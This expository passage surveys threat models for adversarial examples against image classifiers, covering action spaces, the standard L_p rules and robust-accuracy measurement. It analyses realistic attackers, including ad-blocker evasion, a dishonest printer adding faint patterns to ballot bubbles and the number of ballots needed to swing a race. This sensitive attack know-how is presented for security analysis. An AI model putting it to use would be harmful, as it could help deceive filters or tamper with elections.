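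Some of these spaces contain others. An unconstrained attacker can do everything the others can. An undetectable change also preserves the content, so an attacker who only has to preserve content has at least as many options as one whose changes must be undetectable. The non-suspicious and content-constrained spaces overlap, but neither contains the other, because a garish spam email delivers its advertisement but looks suspicious, while a holiday photograph looks real but advertises nothing.

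Indistinguishability is also a matter of degree. An attacker may benefit from making a change harder to notice without needing it to be invisible, and Gilmer and colleagues account for this by referring to the probability that someone will notice.

### What the scheme takes from earlier work

Gilmer and colleagues present their scheme as an extension of two earlier ones. The older is by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, who developed their 2006 classification of attacks into a formal game. For attacks that leave the training data alone, which they call exploratory, the game runs as follows:

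1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A for producing inputs.
3. H turns a training set into a classifier f, and A produces inputs, using whatever the attacker knows about f and the training set.
4. The players add up the cost C(x, f(x), y) over all these inputs, where x is an input and y its true label.

The cost function allows some errors to matter more than others. Gilmer and colleagues simplify it to whether the output is right or wrong, though they say more general costs could be interesting for particular systems.

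Barreno and colleagues generally assume that the attacker can submit anything, and add restrictions where the setting imposes them. Deep learning researchers usually began with a tight restriction instead. Barreno and colleagues also distinguish a spammer who has to deliver one specific message from a spammer who is content to get any message through, and call the first kind of attack "targeted". Gilmer and colleagues treat this as a difference in starting point.

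For the sense of "targeted" that concerns the wrong label, and for the levels of knowledge, Gilmer and colleagues follow Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), who introduced the JSMA attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Papernot and colleagues list four goals:

- make the model less confident;
- get any wrong label;
- produce some input that gets a chosen label;
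- make a particular input get a chosen label.

The last two goals differ only in whether the attacker has a starting point. Gilmer and colleagues make the starting point a separate part of the game, so it can vary independently of the goal.

Papernot and colleagues also describe five levels of knowledge. The strongest attacker knows both the network and its training data. Three others know only the network, have only similar training data, or can only submit inputs and see the results. The weakest has a collection of inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reduce these to white-box, black-box and black-box with limited queries. Their main addition is the list of action spaces, since neither earlier scheme sorts attackers by the kind of input they may submit.

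Researchers still usually describe an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, uses all three, along with the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle when the attack takes place.

### The standard rules

Gilmer and colleagues then ask which game researchers had actually been playing. They surveyed papers that proposed defences against small perturbations and gave security as the reason. Many of these papers did not state their rules clearly, but their experiments were so alike that Gilmer and colleagues could infer a common set for well over fifty of them. They call these the standard rules:

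- The attacker receives a starting point x, drawn at random from the data.
- The attacker may submit x + δ for any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.
- The attacker wins if the model makes an error, which may have to be a particular one.
- The defender moves first, and the defence has to withstand whatever the attacker then does.

The order of moves is the least certain of these. Papers that proposed ways to detect attacks or defend against black-box attackers often left the order unclear. Gilmer and colleagues assume that the defender moves first because this seemed to be the more common position.

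The standard rules match none of the five action spaces. Three of the spaces have no assigned starting point, and content-preserving perturbations can be far larger than any ε in use. The indistinguishable perturbation is the closest match, because nobody can see a small enough L_p change. But many changes that are hard to see are large in every L_p norm. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving an image sideways by one pixel.

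Suppose a 28-by-28 image is black on the left half and white on the right. Moving the edge one pixel to the right turns a column of 28 white pixels black. The change is 28 under L_0, about 5.3 under L_2 and 1, the maximum possible, under L_∞. On MNIST images, which are the same size, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L_2 change of only 1.36 to reach the easiest wrong label.

Raising ε until it covers such shifts doesn't help, because some images at a given L_2 distance from the original are obviously altered, while others take a long time to tell from it. Whether someone notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have any reason to be suspicious, which no L_p norm measures. Gilmer and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the weak motivation for the standard rules, rather than to a sixth action space missing from their list. They found no convincing example of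 a real attacker who needs an indistinguishable change.

Researchers still use these rules. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), on models that turn images and instructions into actions, describes an L_∞ limit on the perturbation as "the field-standard threat model". In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), the attacker may alter an AI agent's observations by at most ε under L_∞, and knows all the weights of the model the agent uses to predict its surroundings. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a threat model as a measure of perturbations together with a threshold. This definition covers the attacker's action space but not the attacker's goal, knowledge or timing.

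Assuming a clean starting point can also mislead people who deploy a defence. Some defences come with a proof, called a certificate, that no change below a certain size can alter the label of a given input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a deployed model cannot distinguish clean inputs from altered ones. Suppose an attacker darkens the image in the two-pixel example from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.3), which gets the target label. The new image is 0.18 from the boundary under L_2. A certificate that no smaller change can alter its label would be correct, but it would protect the label the attacker wanted.

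### Where the optimisation attack fits

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a place on every part of the game.

| Part of the game | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|
| Goal | Targeted: one chosen wrong label |
| Knowledge | White-box |
| Starting point | A given image, normally from a standard test set |
| Action space | Any valid image, but the smaller the L_0, L_2 or L_∞ change, the better |
| Order of moves | The defender trains the network, then the attacker responds |
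| Repetition | None |

They describe the white-box assumption as "conservative and realistic", since an attacker without access can use a substitute network.

Carlini and Wagner's action space has no ε because they look for a minimum distance instead of working within a fixed budget, but this difference from the standard rules matters little in practice.

Whether the attacker can choose the starting image matters more. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on MNIST from an all-black image and an all-white one, and found that the network already classified the black image as a 1 and the white image as an 8. An attacker who wanted either label and could choose the starting image would not have needed to change any pixels.

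Carlini and Wagner wrote that each domain needs its own distance measure, passed "no judgement" on which of their three L_p norms was best for images, and left the search for a good measure to future work. They did not say that these norms describe what real attackers can do. They used them because most earlier researchers had used one of the three, and because the proponents of defensive distillation had argued that it was secure under two of them. They were therefore testing the defence under its proponents' own rules, which Carlini and colleagues later recommended as general practice. If a defence is supposed to withstand L_2 changes up to 1.5, an attack with a small L_∞ change may reveal something useful about it, but only an attack within the L_2 limit counts as breaking it.

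The footnote that excludes hidden voice commands follows from the same set-up, because without an original recording there is no δ to measure. Gilmer and colleagues include these commands, and for them the attacker's action space depends on who is in the room. If nobody is listening, the attacker can play any sound.

Carlini and Wagner's comment on malware is closer to Gilmer and colleagues' way of thinking. They write that an attacker has entirely defeated a malware classifier if slight modifications make a malicious file pass as harmless while it remains malware. The requirement that the file remain malware is a content constraint. The modifications don't have to be slight, however, because a heavily rewritten virus that gets through does just as much damage.

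### The two-pixel classifier under other rules

The two-pixel classifier gives the target label to every image for which 3x₁ + 4x₂ is below 3. Suppose this label means "owner" and opens a door, and the attacker is not the owner. The label is then wrong for any image they submit.

An attacker who can submit any image needs no gradient, constant c or search. The images with the target label form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.75), which covers 37.5% of the unit square. An all-black image opens the door, and an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier and guesses at random has a 90% chance of getting in within five tries.

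Under the standard rules, the same classifier looks much safer. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in the rest of the square, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.05, the attacker succeeds only about 14% of the time, even with full knowledge of the classifier.

Now suppose that the label means "not spam", and that the advertisement is readable only if the second pixel is at least 0.6. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), Carlini and Wagner's method finds the closest image with the target label, (0.44, 0.42). Nobody could read the advertisement in that image, so it is useless to the spammer. The spammer can instead submit (0, 0.6), which is about five times as far from the original but is readable and has the target label. The content constraint does make the task harder, because only 3.75% of the readable images get through. Random guessing would take about 27 tries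 on average, so a search guided by the gradient would be worthwhile.

A real face recognition system would not accept a third of all possible images, so even an unconstrained attacker would probably have to search for one it accepts. The attacker would still have no reason to measure that image's distance from any particular original.

### One method and many possible games

Carlini and Wagner's optimisation problem is a way of playing one version of the game. Gilmer and colleagues dispute the choice of this version and the claim that a defence which does better at it makes a system more secure, but they do not dispute how well Carlini and Wagner play it.

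The method can be adapted to other rules. In the spam example, the attacker could drop the distance term, add the condition x₂ ≥ 0.6 and still use gradient descent to lower f. Optimisation would therefore still be useful for finding adversarial examples if researchers abandoned the standard rules.

The standard rules also have defenders, some of whom criticise them too. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, concede that the L_p threat model is "highly limited" and cite Gilmer and colleagues on the point. But they value it for being well defined, and they argue that a model that fails against L_p perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. This argument is convincing when a realistic attacker could also make small perturbations, as when the attacker only has to preserve the content of a photograph. It is less convincing when a constraint rules out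 small changes, as in the spam example. Carlini and colleagues accept that a model that withstands L_p perturbations may still be open to a more realistic attack.

A game can also be well defined without a distance measure. In September 2018, two months after Gilmer and colleagues released their paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models have to tell birds from bicycles. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. The attacker may submit any picture that a panel of people unanimously judges to be clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle, so the action space is content-constrained input. Defenders publish their models in full, attackers respond in weekly rounds, and the first defence to survive 90 days wins the main prize.

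A model in this contest may also decline to answer. To prevent a model from winning by never answering, Brown and colleagues require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. The contest does not represent any real system, so it meets only some of Gilmer and colleagues' criteria. Under the L_p rules, a computer can check thousands of attacks, but here people have to look at every submission because no formula can determine whether a picture clearly shows a bird. Brown and colleagues therefore proposed a limit of ten attacks per team per day.

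## Whether real attackers need their changes to be small

An attacker needs an undetectable change only when they are limited to a particular original, someone who would object will see the result, and that person could tell an altered version from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that puts an attacker in this position. They sketched attacks that seemed plausible to them and asked what would limit each attacker. They call the sketches only a first step and don't claim to know the systems in detail.

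### Who sees the input

The answer depends mostly on whether a person sees or hears the input, and on whose side that person is.

| Attack | Who sees or hears the input | Their role | Action space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally | Viewers who haven't paid | Accomplices | Content-preserving |
| Posting a compromising picture to harass the person in it | Other users of the site | Neutral | Content-preserving |
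| Posting any obscene picture | Other users of the site | Neutral, but may report it | Content-constrained |
| Giving orders to someone else's voice assistant | People in the room, if any | Opponents | Non-suspicious, or unconstrained if nobody is there |
| Getting a banned person past cameras and guards | The guards | Opponents | Non-suspicious |
| Sending spam | The recipient | Target of the advertisement | Content-constrained |
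| Spreading malware | Nobody | None | Content-constrained |
| Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition | Only the thief | None | Unconstrained |

A pirate streaming a boxing match starts from a fixed original but can change it a lot. Viewers want the stream to get past the copyright filter, so they put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of somebody's television screen. Gilmer and colleagues cite pirates who hid whole films inside 360-degree videos.

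People who come across a harassing picture do not check it for signs of editing, even though they are not helping the attacker. The picture does harm as long as they recognise the victim. If they report it, they will do so because of what it shows, not because of the odd border around it.

Where there are guards, visible tampering can give an attacker away. In Gilmer and colleagues' example, several people are on a list of banned faces and want to get any one of them inside. The guards make sure that everyone's face is uncovered and watch for suspicious behaviour, but they don't know the banned faces, so a disguise only has to pass for a real face.

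The voice assistant is a weaker example, as Gilmer and colleagues admit. The attacker hides an order to unlock a security system or buy something in a voicemail or a television advertisement. Secrecy matters only if someone is listening and the device doesn't confirm the order aloud. Even then, the attacker can use either a short burst of unintelligible noise or a recording that is 99% similar to an innocent one. Which sounds less suspicious depends on the room. The attacker can also create an innocent-sounding clip from scratch.

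Recipients of spam have never seen an earlier version of the email, so spammers don't need to keep their changes small. Spammers who put their text into pictures often create the whole picture from scratch to get past the filter. Malware only has to run, and its writers already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it, which changes far more of the file than a small perturbation would.

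So none of these attackers has both a fixed original and a hostile audience. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case that required indistinguishable changes. They accept that many attackers would gain from being harder to notice, because they could deny the attack more easily or keep it going for longer. But an attacker who merely prefers a subtle change can use a more obvious one if the subtle one fails, or start from a different original.

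### The examples that researchers had given

Papers on defences against small perturbations sometimes mentioned real attacks. Gilmer and colleagues checked whether these attacks fitted the standard rules, then asked how likely an attacker with the stated goal would be to choose a small perturbation over a method that involves no machine learning.

The most common example was a stop sign altered so slightly that people still read it correctly but a self-driving car does not, although the altered signs researchers had made carried large, obvious stickers. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no expertise and works in any light, from any angle and against every classifier. Wind also knocks signs down, so the designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs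 anyway.

Attackers have a reason to avoid attention, because a fallen sign gets repaired within days, while a subtly altered one might stay up for months and affect only driverless cars. But ordinary-looking graffiti or scratches would also avoid attention, and these can be as large as the attacker likes.

A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. The driver has a reason to keep the plate looking normal, since police who stop the car for something else may notice the change. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who receives a ticket by mistake can challenge it in court, so a misreading would achieve little except to bring in a human reviewer. The driver would do better with a spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud, all of which also stop a human reviewer from reading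 the plate.

The altered cheque fails for a similar reason. Papernot and colleagues suggested that someone could alter a cheque so that a bank's network reads a larger amount than the one written. But a teller who later looks at the image will see that the amount doesn't match the transaction, and the bank will reverse the payment. A traditional forgery, with the larger amount visibly written on the cheque, fools both the network and the teller.

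In another example, researchers printed glasses that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. They imagined a checkpoint that admits only people on an approved list. If there is a guard, the attacker would prefer a good prosthetic mask, since it fools the guard as well as the camera. The guard may also compare the attacker's face with the photograph the system matched it to. If the guard doesn't compare them, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious, so the glasses can be as noticeable as ordinary glasses.

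Two papers on malware limited the attacker to changing a few of the features that a detector extracts from a file. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would restrict themselves this way. Malware authors care about the detector's features only when doing so helps the file evade detection.

The result of this test depends on how much effort the alternatives take, which changes over time. In 2018, designing a perturbation for a stop sign took skill, and the result might not have worked on the car's real system. For a purely digital image and a model that anyone can download, a small perturbation may be the easiest method. The test also concerns what an attacker would choose, not what they are limited to. An attacker who prefers small perturbations may still be able to use larger ones, so a defence against small ones keeps them out only if larger ones are useless to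 them.

### What people notice

An L_p limit would be a poor model even of an attacker who needed an undetectable change. For example, shifting a black-white edge by one pixel in a 28-by-28 image is barely visible but has an L_2 size of about 5.3. Changes that anyone would see can have the same L_2 size. Altering all 784 pixels by 0.19 each is enough to turn white into light grey and black into dark grey. Altering only 28 pixels of a handwritten 7 can erase a horizontal bar 14 pixels long and 2 thick, leaving something close to a 1. A limit of 5.3 therefore lets the attacker change what the picture shows, and any lower limit forbids a shift that hardly anyone would notice.

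The mismatch is worse for an attacker who only has to preserve content. Gilmer and colleagues used handwritten digits as a stand-in for the harassing picture, and required only that the altered image clearly show the original digit. They attacked a model by Aleksander Madry and colleagues that nobody had broken with L_∞ changes of up to 0.3. They changed the background freely but left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched, and the model failed on every image. An even simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random place and angle. It needed no knowledge of the model and typically found an error within six tries.

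The changes to the background were large under every L_p norm. An L_p limit loose enough to allow them would also have allowed pictures of other digits, so the standard rules could not describe this attacker at any value of ε.

### Advertisements that an ad-blocker cannot see

Four months after Gilmer and colleagues' paper, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) offered a counterexample in *AdVersarial*. Most ad-blockers recognise advertisements by their web addresses or by the page's code, and publishers keep changing the code to evade them. A perceptual ad-blocker instead analyses the image the user would see. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the usual small-perturbation rules are "entirely appropriate" here. An advertising network has to show the advertisement a client has paid for, cannot keep trying new ones until one gets through, and doesn't want to spoil the page for the reader. Because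 the ad-blocker runs on the user's own computer, the network can also download it and study it.

They attacked seven visual classifiers, some taken from existing tools and others built to imitate such tools. Changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 always fooled two classifiers that judge whether a picture is an advertisement. For a classifier that examines a screenshot of the whole page, they made a 20-kilobyte pattern that a publisher can tile over the page at 99% transparency. They designed the pattern using 200 screenshots of news sites, and it hid every advertisement from the classifier in 20 screenshots of other sites.

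One of their attacks also shows that a change can be invisible without being small in an L_p norm. A simple tool recognised the AdChoices logo, which marks many online advertisements, by comparing a coarse summary of each image with a template. Small L_p changes had no effect on the summary, but adding up to three transparent rows and columns at the edge of the logo defeated the tool without changing how the logo looked on the page.

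This attacker starts from a fixed original and prefers subtle changes but doesn't need them. Readers never see the unaltered advertisement, so they can't notice a slight grain or a thin border by comparison. If a defence stopped all changes of up to 2/255, the network could try 8/255, or redraw the background, and still sell the product. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the action space is content-preserving perturbation, and the attacker has a strong incentive to be discreet.

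The ad-blocking example is more convincing when it comes to effort. Once someone has computed a faint digital pattern, a publisher can use it on thousands of pages with almost no extra work. Facebook was already using an easier method, scrambling the page code behind the word "Sponsored" so that ad-blockers searching for the word could not find it. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that this fails against a blocker that looks only at the finished page. A publisher would have good reason to choose a small perturbation there.

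In another of their attacks, a Facebook user called Jerry posts a picture that makes the ad-blocker mistake a neighbouring post, by Tom, for an advertisement and hide it. Jerry can start from any picture that other users would find unremarkable, rather than from a fixed original.

### Ballots that look blank

Voters in most of the United States mark paper ballots by filling in a bubble next to a candidate's name. A scanner detects which bubbles are filled, and some researchers have proposed neural networks for this task. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who breaks into the firm that prints the ballots. The attacker adds a faint pattern to one candidate's bubble, so that it looks empty to the voter but the scanner reads it as filled.

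In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a larger scale. They assumed white-box access because the US voting equipment guidelines, VVSG 2.0, forbid manufacturers to keep their specifications proprietary. This rule may not oblige a manufacturer to publish every parameter of a trained network. Kamal and colleagues also argued that ballot printers are often small firms with weaker computer security than the makers of voting machines.

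Here the attacker has a reason to keep the change small. The attacker cannot choose the starting image, because the bubble has to look blank. The voter is an opponent who looks directly at the bubble and can compare it with the other candidates' unaltered ones. Strictly, the attacker only has to avoid raising suspicion, and the voter might blame a few specks on poor printing. But a much larger change would look like a filled bubble, so a scanner that withstood all the faint patterns would leave this attacker with few options.

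Kamal and colleagues ran six attacks on four classifiers at six sizes of change, with 1,000 images for each combination, and printed and scanned all 144,000 results. Three attacks limited the L_∞, L_2 or L_1 size of the change, and the other three were variants of L_0. Six election security experts looked at printed examples and chose the largest changes they considered undetectable. Kamal and colleagues used the most common choice for each attack. For two of the L_0 attacks this was a single pixel, and all three L_0 attacks had little effect once printed. The table gives robust accuracy for the other three attacks.

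| Classifier | L_∞, screen | L_∞, paper | L_1, screen | L_1, paper | L_2, screen | L_2, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (a linear classifier) | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 0% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97.1% | 0% | 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 50.3% |

On screen, the L_2 and L_∞ attacks worked best. When the images were printed, L_1 worked best against three of the four classifiers, and L_2 worked best against the fourth, the SVM. The L_∞ attack stopped working entirely against VGG-16 and ResNet-20 after printing, probably because a laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots.

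Half of the images in each test were filled bubbles, which a dishonest printer cannot alter. An accuracy of 50% usually means that the classifier misread every blank bubble and no filled ones, which is complete success for this attacker. The advantage of L_2 and L_∞ over L_1 on screen therefore seems to come from filled bubbles, which are irrelevant to the proposed crime. The differences on printed bubbles matter more, but on ResNet-20 even the L_1 attack left accuracy at 97.1%, compared with 97.6% on unaltered printed bubbles.

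The limits on visibility are less certain than they appear in the table. Kamal and colleagues used an L_1 size of 20 throughout, but for CaiT five of the six experts had set the limit at 4 and the other had set it at 2. At 4, the printed attack left accuracy at 74.6%, so it still fooled CaiT on about half of the blank bubbles. At 2, it had no effect. The L_2 attack on CaiT is better supported, since four of the experts accepted the size used or a larger one. For ResNet-20, five of the six accepted an L_1 size of 20. Whether a change of a given L_1 size was visible therefore depended on which classifier was attacked, because the patterns differed.

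#### How many ballots the attacker needs

Kamal and colleagues also worked out how many altered ballots would change a result. Suppose that 45% of voters choose candidate B, 43% choose A and 12% leave the race blank, and that the printer favours A. An altered ballot has one of three effects:

- If the voter leaves the race blank, A gains a vote.
- If the voter chooses A, nothing changes.
- If the voter chooses B, the scanner sees two votes, and officials discard both.

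On average, each altered ballot reduces B's lead by 0.12 + 0.45 = 0.57 votes. B leads by 2% of the ballots, so altering 3.5% of them (0.02/0.57) gives A an even chance of winning. With 34,000 voters, their formula gives about 5% of the ballots, or 1,700, as the number to alter for a 95% chance.

The calculation assumes that the scanner misreads every altered bubble and that nobody corrects a double vote. Mahmood and colleagues say the scanner should return such a ballot to the voter, who can ask for a new one. If only 30% submit the ballot anyway, as in their example, the average effect falls to 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.255 votes. The attacker then needs to alter 7.8% of the ballots for an even chance, and about 1,200 voters will be told that they voted twice when they filled in only one bubble. Mahmood and colleagues worry about voters who are told this repeatedly, but 1,200 single cases in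 one district would probably attract attention too.

The attack also needs a close race that many voters skip. In the five battleground states that Mahmood and colleagues list, 21 of 776 state legislative races in 2020 had margins within 2%. They think a presidential race is an unlikely target, because almost everyone votes in it.

#### Whether it passes the test

The attacker's biggest obstacle is the paper ballot. VotingWorks' *Software Independence*, part of the documentation for a voting system, explains that if altered software makes a scanner misread ballots, officials can still check the outcome with a post-election audit. In a risk-limiting audit, people examine a random sample of the paper ballots, and do a full count if the sample doesn't support the reported winner. An audit also works against a dishonest printer who adds a pattern too faint for the voter to see, because the auditor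 won't see it either, and will read the bubble as blank and count the vote correctly. Kamal and colleagues don't include audits in their model. Mahmood and colleagues note that an audit can reveal a wrong outcome without revealing its cause.

Researchers had already found other ways to tamper with an election, including unprotected ports on voting machines and ways to manipulate the files that define an election. These require access to the machines or their files, which someone who has broken into a printing firm may not have. An audit of the paper ballots would also expose a false count produced by these methods, so audits don't give an attacker a reason to prefer them to the faint pattern.

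There is also no known target. Both teams attacked common classifiers they had trained themselves, and when Mahmood and colleagues wrote in 2025, no manufacturer's scanner had been certified under VVSG 2.0. The ballot attack still gives a better reason for small changes than any example Gilmer and colleagues rejected. It would be a sensible choice for an attacker who can reach the printer but not the scanners, if the race is close, the classifier is vulnerable and there is no effective audit.

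## How robustness is measured and what the number misses

Kamal and colleagues reported their ballot results as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. Gilmer and colleagues call this the standard measure in papers on defences against small perturbations, and some of those papers use only this one.

### How researchers calculate robust accuracy

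For each test image x with true label y, the researcher runs a fixed-budget attack to find δ_adv, the perturbation within the limit ε that most increases the model's loss. The researcher then adds δ_adv to the image and checks whether the model f still gives the right answer. Robust accuracy is the average over the test images of

1[f(x + δ_adv) = y],

which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula that Gilmer and colleagues print has ≠ in place of =, so it gives the error rate under attack, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy. The attacker may also leave the image alone, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure.

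Robust accuracy is an average, so it does not guarantee that any particular image is safe. In the two-pixel example, with an L_∞ limit of 0.05, the attacker succeeds from about 14% of the possible starting images, so robust accuracy is 86%. The attack always fails on the image (0.5, 0.5), because g starts at 0.5 and the attacker can lower it by only 0.35. It always succeeds on (0.4, 0.5), where g starts at 0.2. The 86% figure therefore applies to an attacker who is given a random starting image. An attacker who can choose the image can succeed every time by starting from (0.4, 0.5).

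The figure also depends on how well the researcher attacks. Finding the exact δ_adv is NP-hard in general, and no known method is fast enough for large networks, so researchers use approximate searches. If a search misses an error, the researcher counts the model as correct on that image. Suppose the attack on the two-pixel classifier darkens only the first pixel. It lowers g by 0.15 instead of 0.35 and succeeds on about 6% of the starting images, so the researcher reports a robust accuracy of 94% when the true figure is 86%. Later researchers have shown that many published figures were much too high.

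The public ranking RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy anyone is known to have obtained for that model. The two figures are 71.28% and 64.20% for one model on CIFAR-10, and 18.50% and 7.40% for another.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The most popular test uses CIFAR-10 and an L_∞ limit of 8/255, so the attacker may change each colour value by up to eight brightness steps. On 2 April 2026, the best model on RobustBench classified 73.71% of attacked images and 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Madry and colleagues' 2018 model gets 44.04% of attacked images right. An ordinary undefended network gets 94.78% of unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones.

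The second-placed model first scored 75.28%, which would have been the record, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Papers have continued to quote the higher figure, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names this model as the most robust based on that figure.

Two papers from later in 2026 report higher numbers, but under different tests, so neither figure is directly comparable with the 73.71%. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the final layer of the record model and measured 76.4% under attacks designed for the new layer. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a model that behaves partly at random, under a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws.

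Bartoldson and colleagues used adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images as the model learns. They added 300 million synthetic images to the real ones. They estimated from several hundred training runs how robustness grows with model size and the amount of data, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024.

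Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the altered versions of the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made their model misclassify. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one of the three people did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid because the attack had changed what the picture showed or made it unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, such as seeing a different animal from the one in the original.

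The robust accuracy of 73.71% counts all 727 images as mistakes by the model. Excluding them raises it to 79.49%. The study is small, and the people who labelled the images had an interest in the result, but it shows that changes within the usual limit of 8/255 can alter the content of a 32-by-32 picture. Robust accuracy can therefore be too low if the attack changes the right answer, as well as too high if the attack misses errors.

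### Submitting ordinary inputs until one works

Gilmer and colleagues propose a simple check on any set of rules, which they call the test-set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed had some test error, so all were open to this attack unless the rules forbade it.

If a model gets a share p of ordinary inputs wrong, an attacker who draws them independently needs 1/p tries on average to find an error. A defence that raises test error therefore makes this attack easier. If an undefended model has a test error of 5% and a hardened version has 13%, the attacker needs 20 tries on average against the undefended model and about 8 against the hardened one. The chance of finding an error within 20 tries is 64% for the undefended model and 94% for the hardened one.

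The figures in this paragraph are invented. Madry and colleagues' model has a test error of 12.86% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.22% for the undefended network on RobustBench. The record holder's error is 6.32%, close to the undefended network's. An attacker trying random test images would need about 16 tries on average to find one that the record holder misclassifies, compared with about 19 for the undefended network.

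Gilmer and colleagues found people using something like this attack for fun. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decided whether a photograph showed a hot dog, posted pictures that fooled it. Some were staged, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume, but others were plain photographs of a granola bar and a traffic cone, presumably taken by people who knew nothing about gradients.

Not every attacker can keep trying different inputs until one gets through. A pirate who wants to stream a particular boxing match has no other input to try. A troll may have many obscene pictures, but benefits only if the filter passes one of them, whereas test error also counts harmless pictures that the filter blocks. The site may also ban the troll after the first attempt, in which case the average number of tries hardly matters.

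Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, in general, a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes over a larger volume of the inputs open to an attacker. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate subsection of the paper. He argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant, and that security depends on whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which calculates a single altered version of each image. A single point has no volume, but on most undefended models this one is very likely to be an error, and the attacker can calculate it directly.

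Both arguments depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker with unlimited attempts can beat a model with 5% test error by submitting ordinary inputs until one is misclassified. With only one attempt, an ordinary input has a 5% chance of success, while a good perturbation has a chance close to 100% if the attacker has access to the model or a similar one. Against an attacker with one attempt, a defence that raises test error to 13% but stops most perturbations is a clear improvement. Goodfellow is right that counting errors is not enough, but Gilmer and colleagues' objection holds wherever attackers can easily make many attempts, as spammers can.

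### How often attackers must appear for a defence to pay

Goodfellow proposes choosing the model that suits the conditions it will meet. He writes that usually some inputs will be hostile, but not all.

Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers. A hardened model loses some accuracy on normal inputs, the loss, and gains some on attacked inputs, the gain. The two models are equally good when

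(1 − q) × loss = q × gain, so q = loss / (loss + gain).

Suppose the undefended model scores 95% on normal inputs and 0% under attack, while the hardened one scores 87% and 50%. The hardened model loses 8 points on normal inputs and gains 50 on adversarial ones, so the two make equally many mistakes when 8/58 of inputs, or about 14%, are adversarial. Below that share, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes overall.

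Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph of this kind from a paper Goodfellow wrote with Harini Kannan and Alexey Kurakin. It compares an undefended model with two hardened ones. A developer would prefer the first hardened model, trained by adversarial logit pairing, only if they believed that at least 7.1% of inputs are hostile and that attackers keep to the stated limit. The second hardened model is never the best choice, although it is more accurate than the first on normal inputs and more robust than the undefended model.

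That can happen because a compromise may lose too much accuracy on both normal and attacked inputs. A third model in the invented example might score 90% on normal inputs and 10% under attack. It would overtake the undefended model only if more than a third of inputs were hostile, and by then the model with 87% and 50% would be well ahead of both.

The break-even share varies widely among real models. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones, mostly of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on normal images. The best undefended model he lists is right 99.5% of the time. The table assumes that every undefended model scores 0% under attack.

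| Hardened model | Undefended model | Loss | Gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | The one on RobustBench | 7.6 | 44.0 | 15% |
| Average of the robust models | Same or similar design | 7.6 | 53.4 | 12% |
| Record holder | The one on RobustBench | 1.1 | 73.7 | 1.5% |
| Record holder | Best known | 5.8 | 73.7 | 7% |

The 1.5% figure makes the defence look better than it is, because the record holder is a much larger network than the undefended one and was trained on far more images. Even so, hardening a model on this dataset clearly adds less test error than it did in 2018, so Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about that extra error is somewhat weaker there. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, Bunzel found an average loss of 17.5 points.

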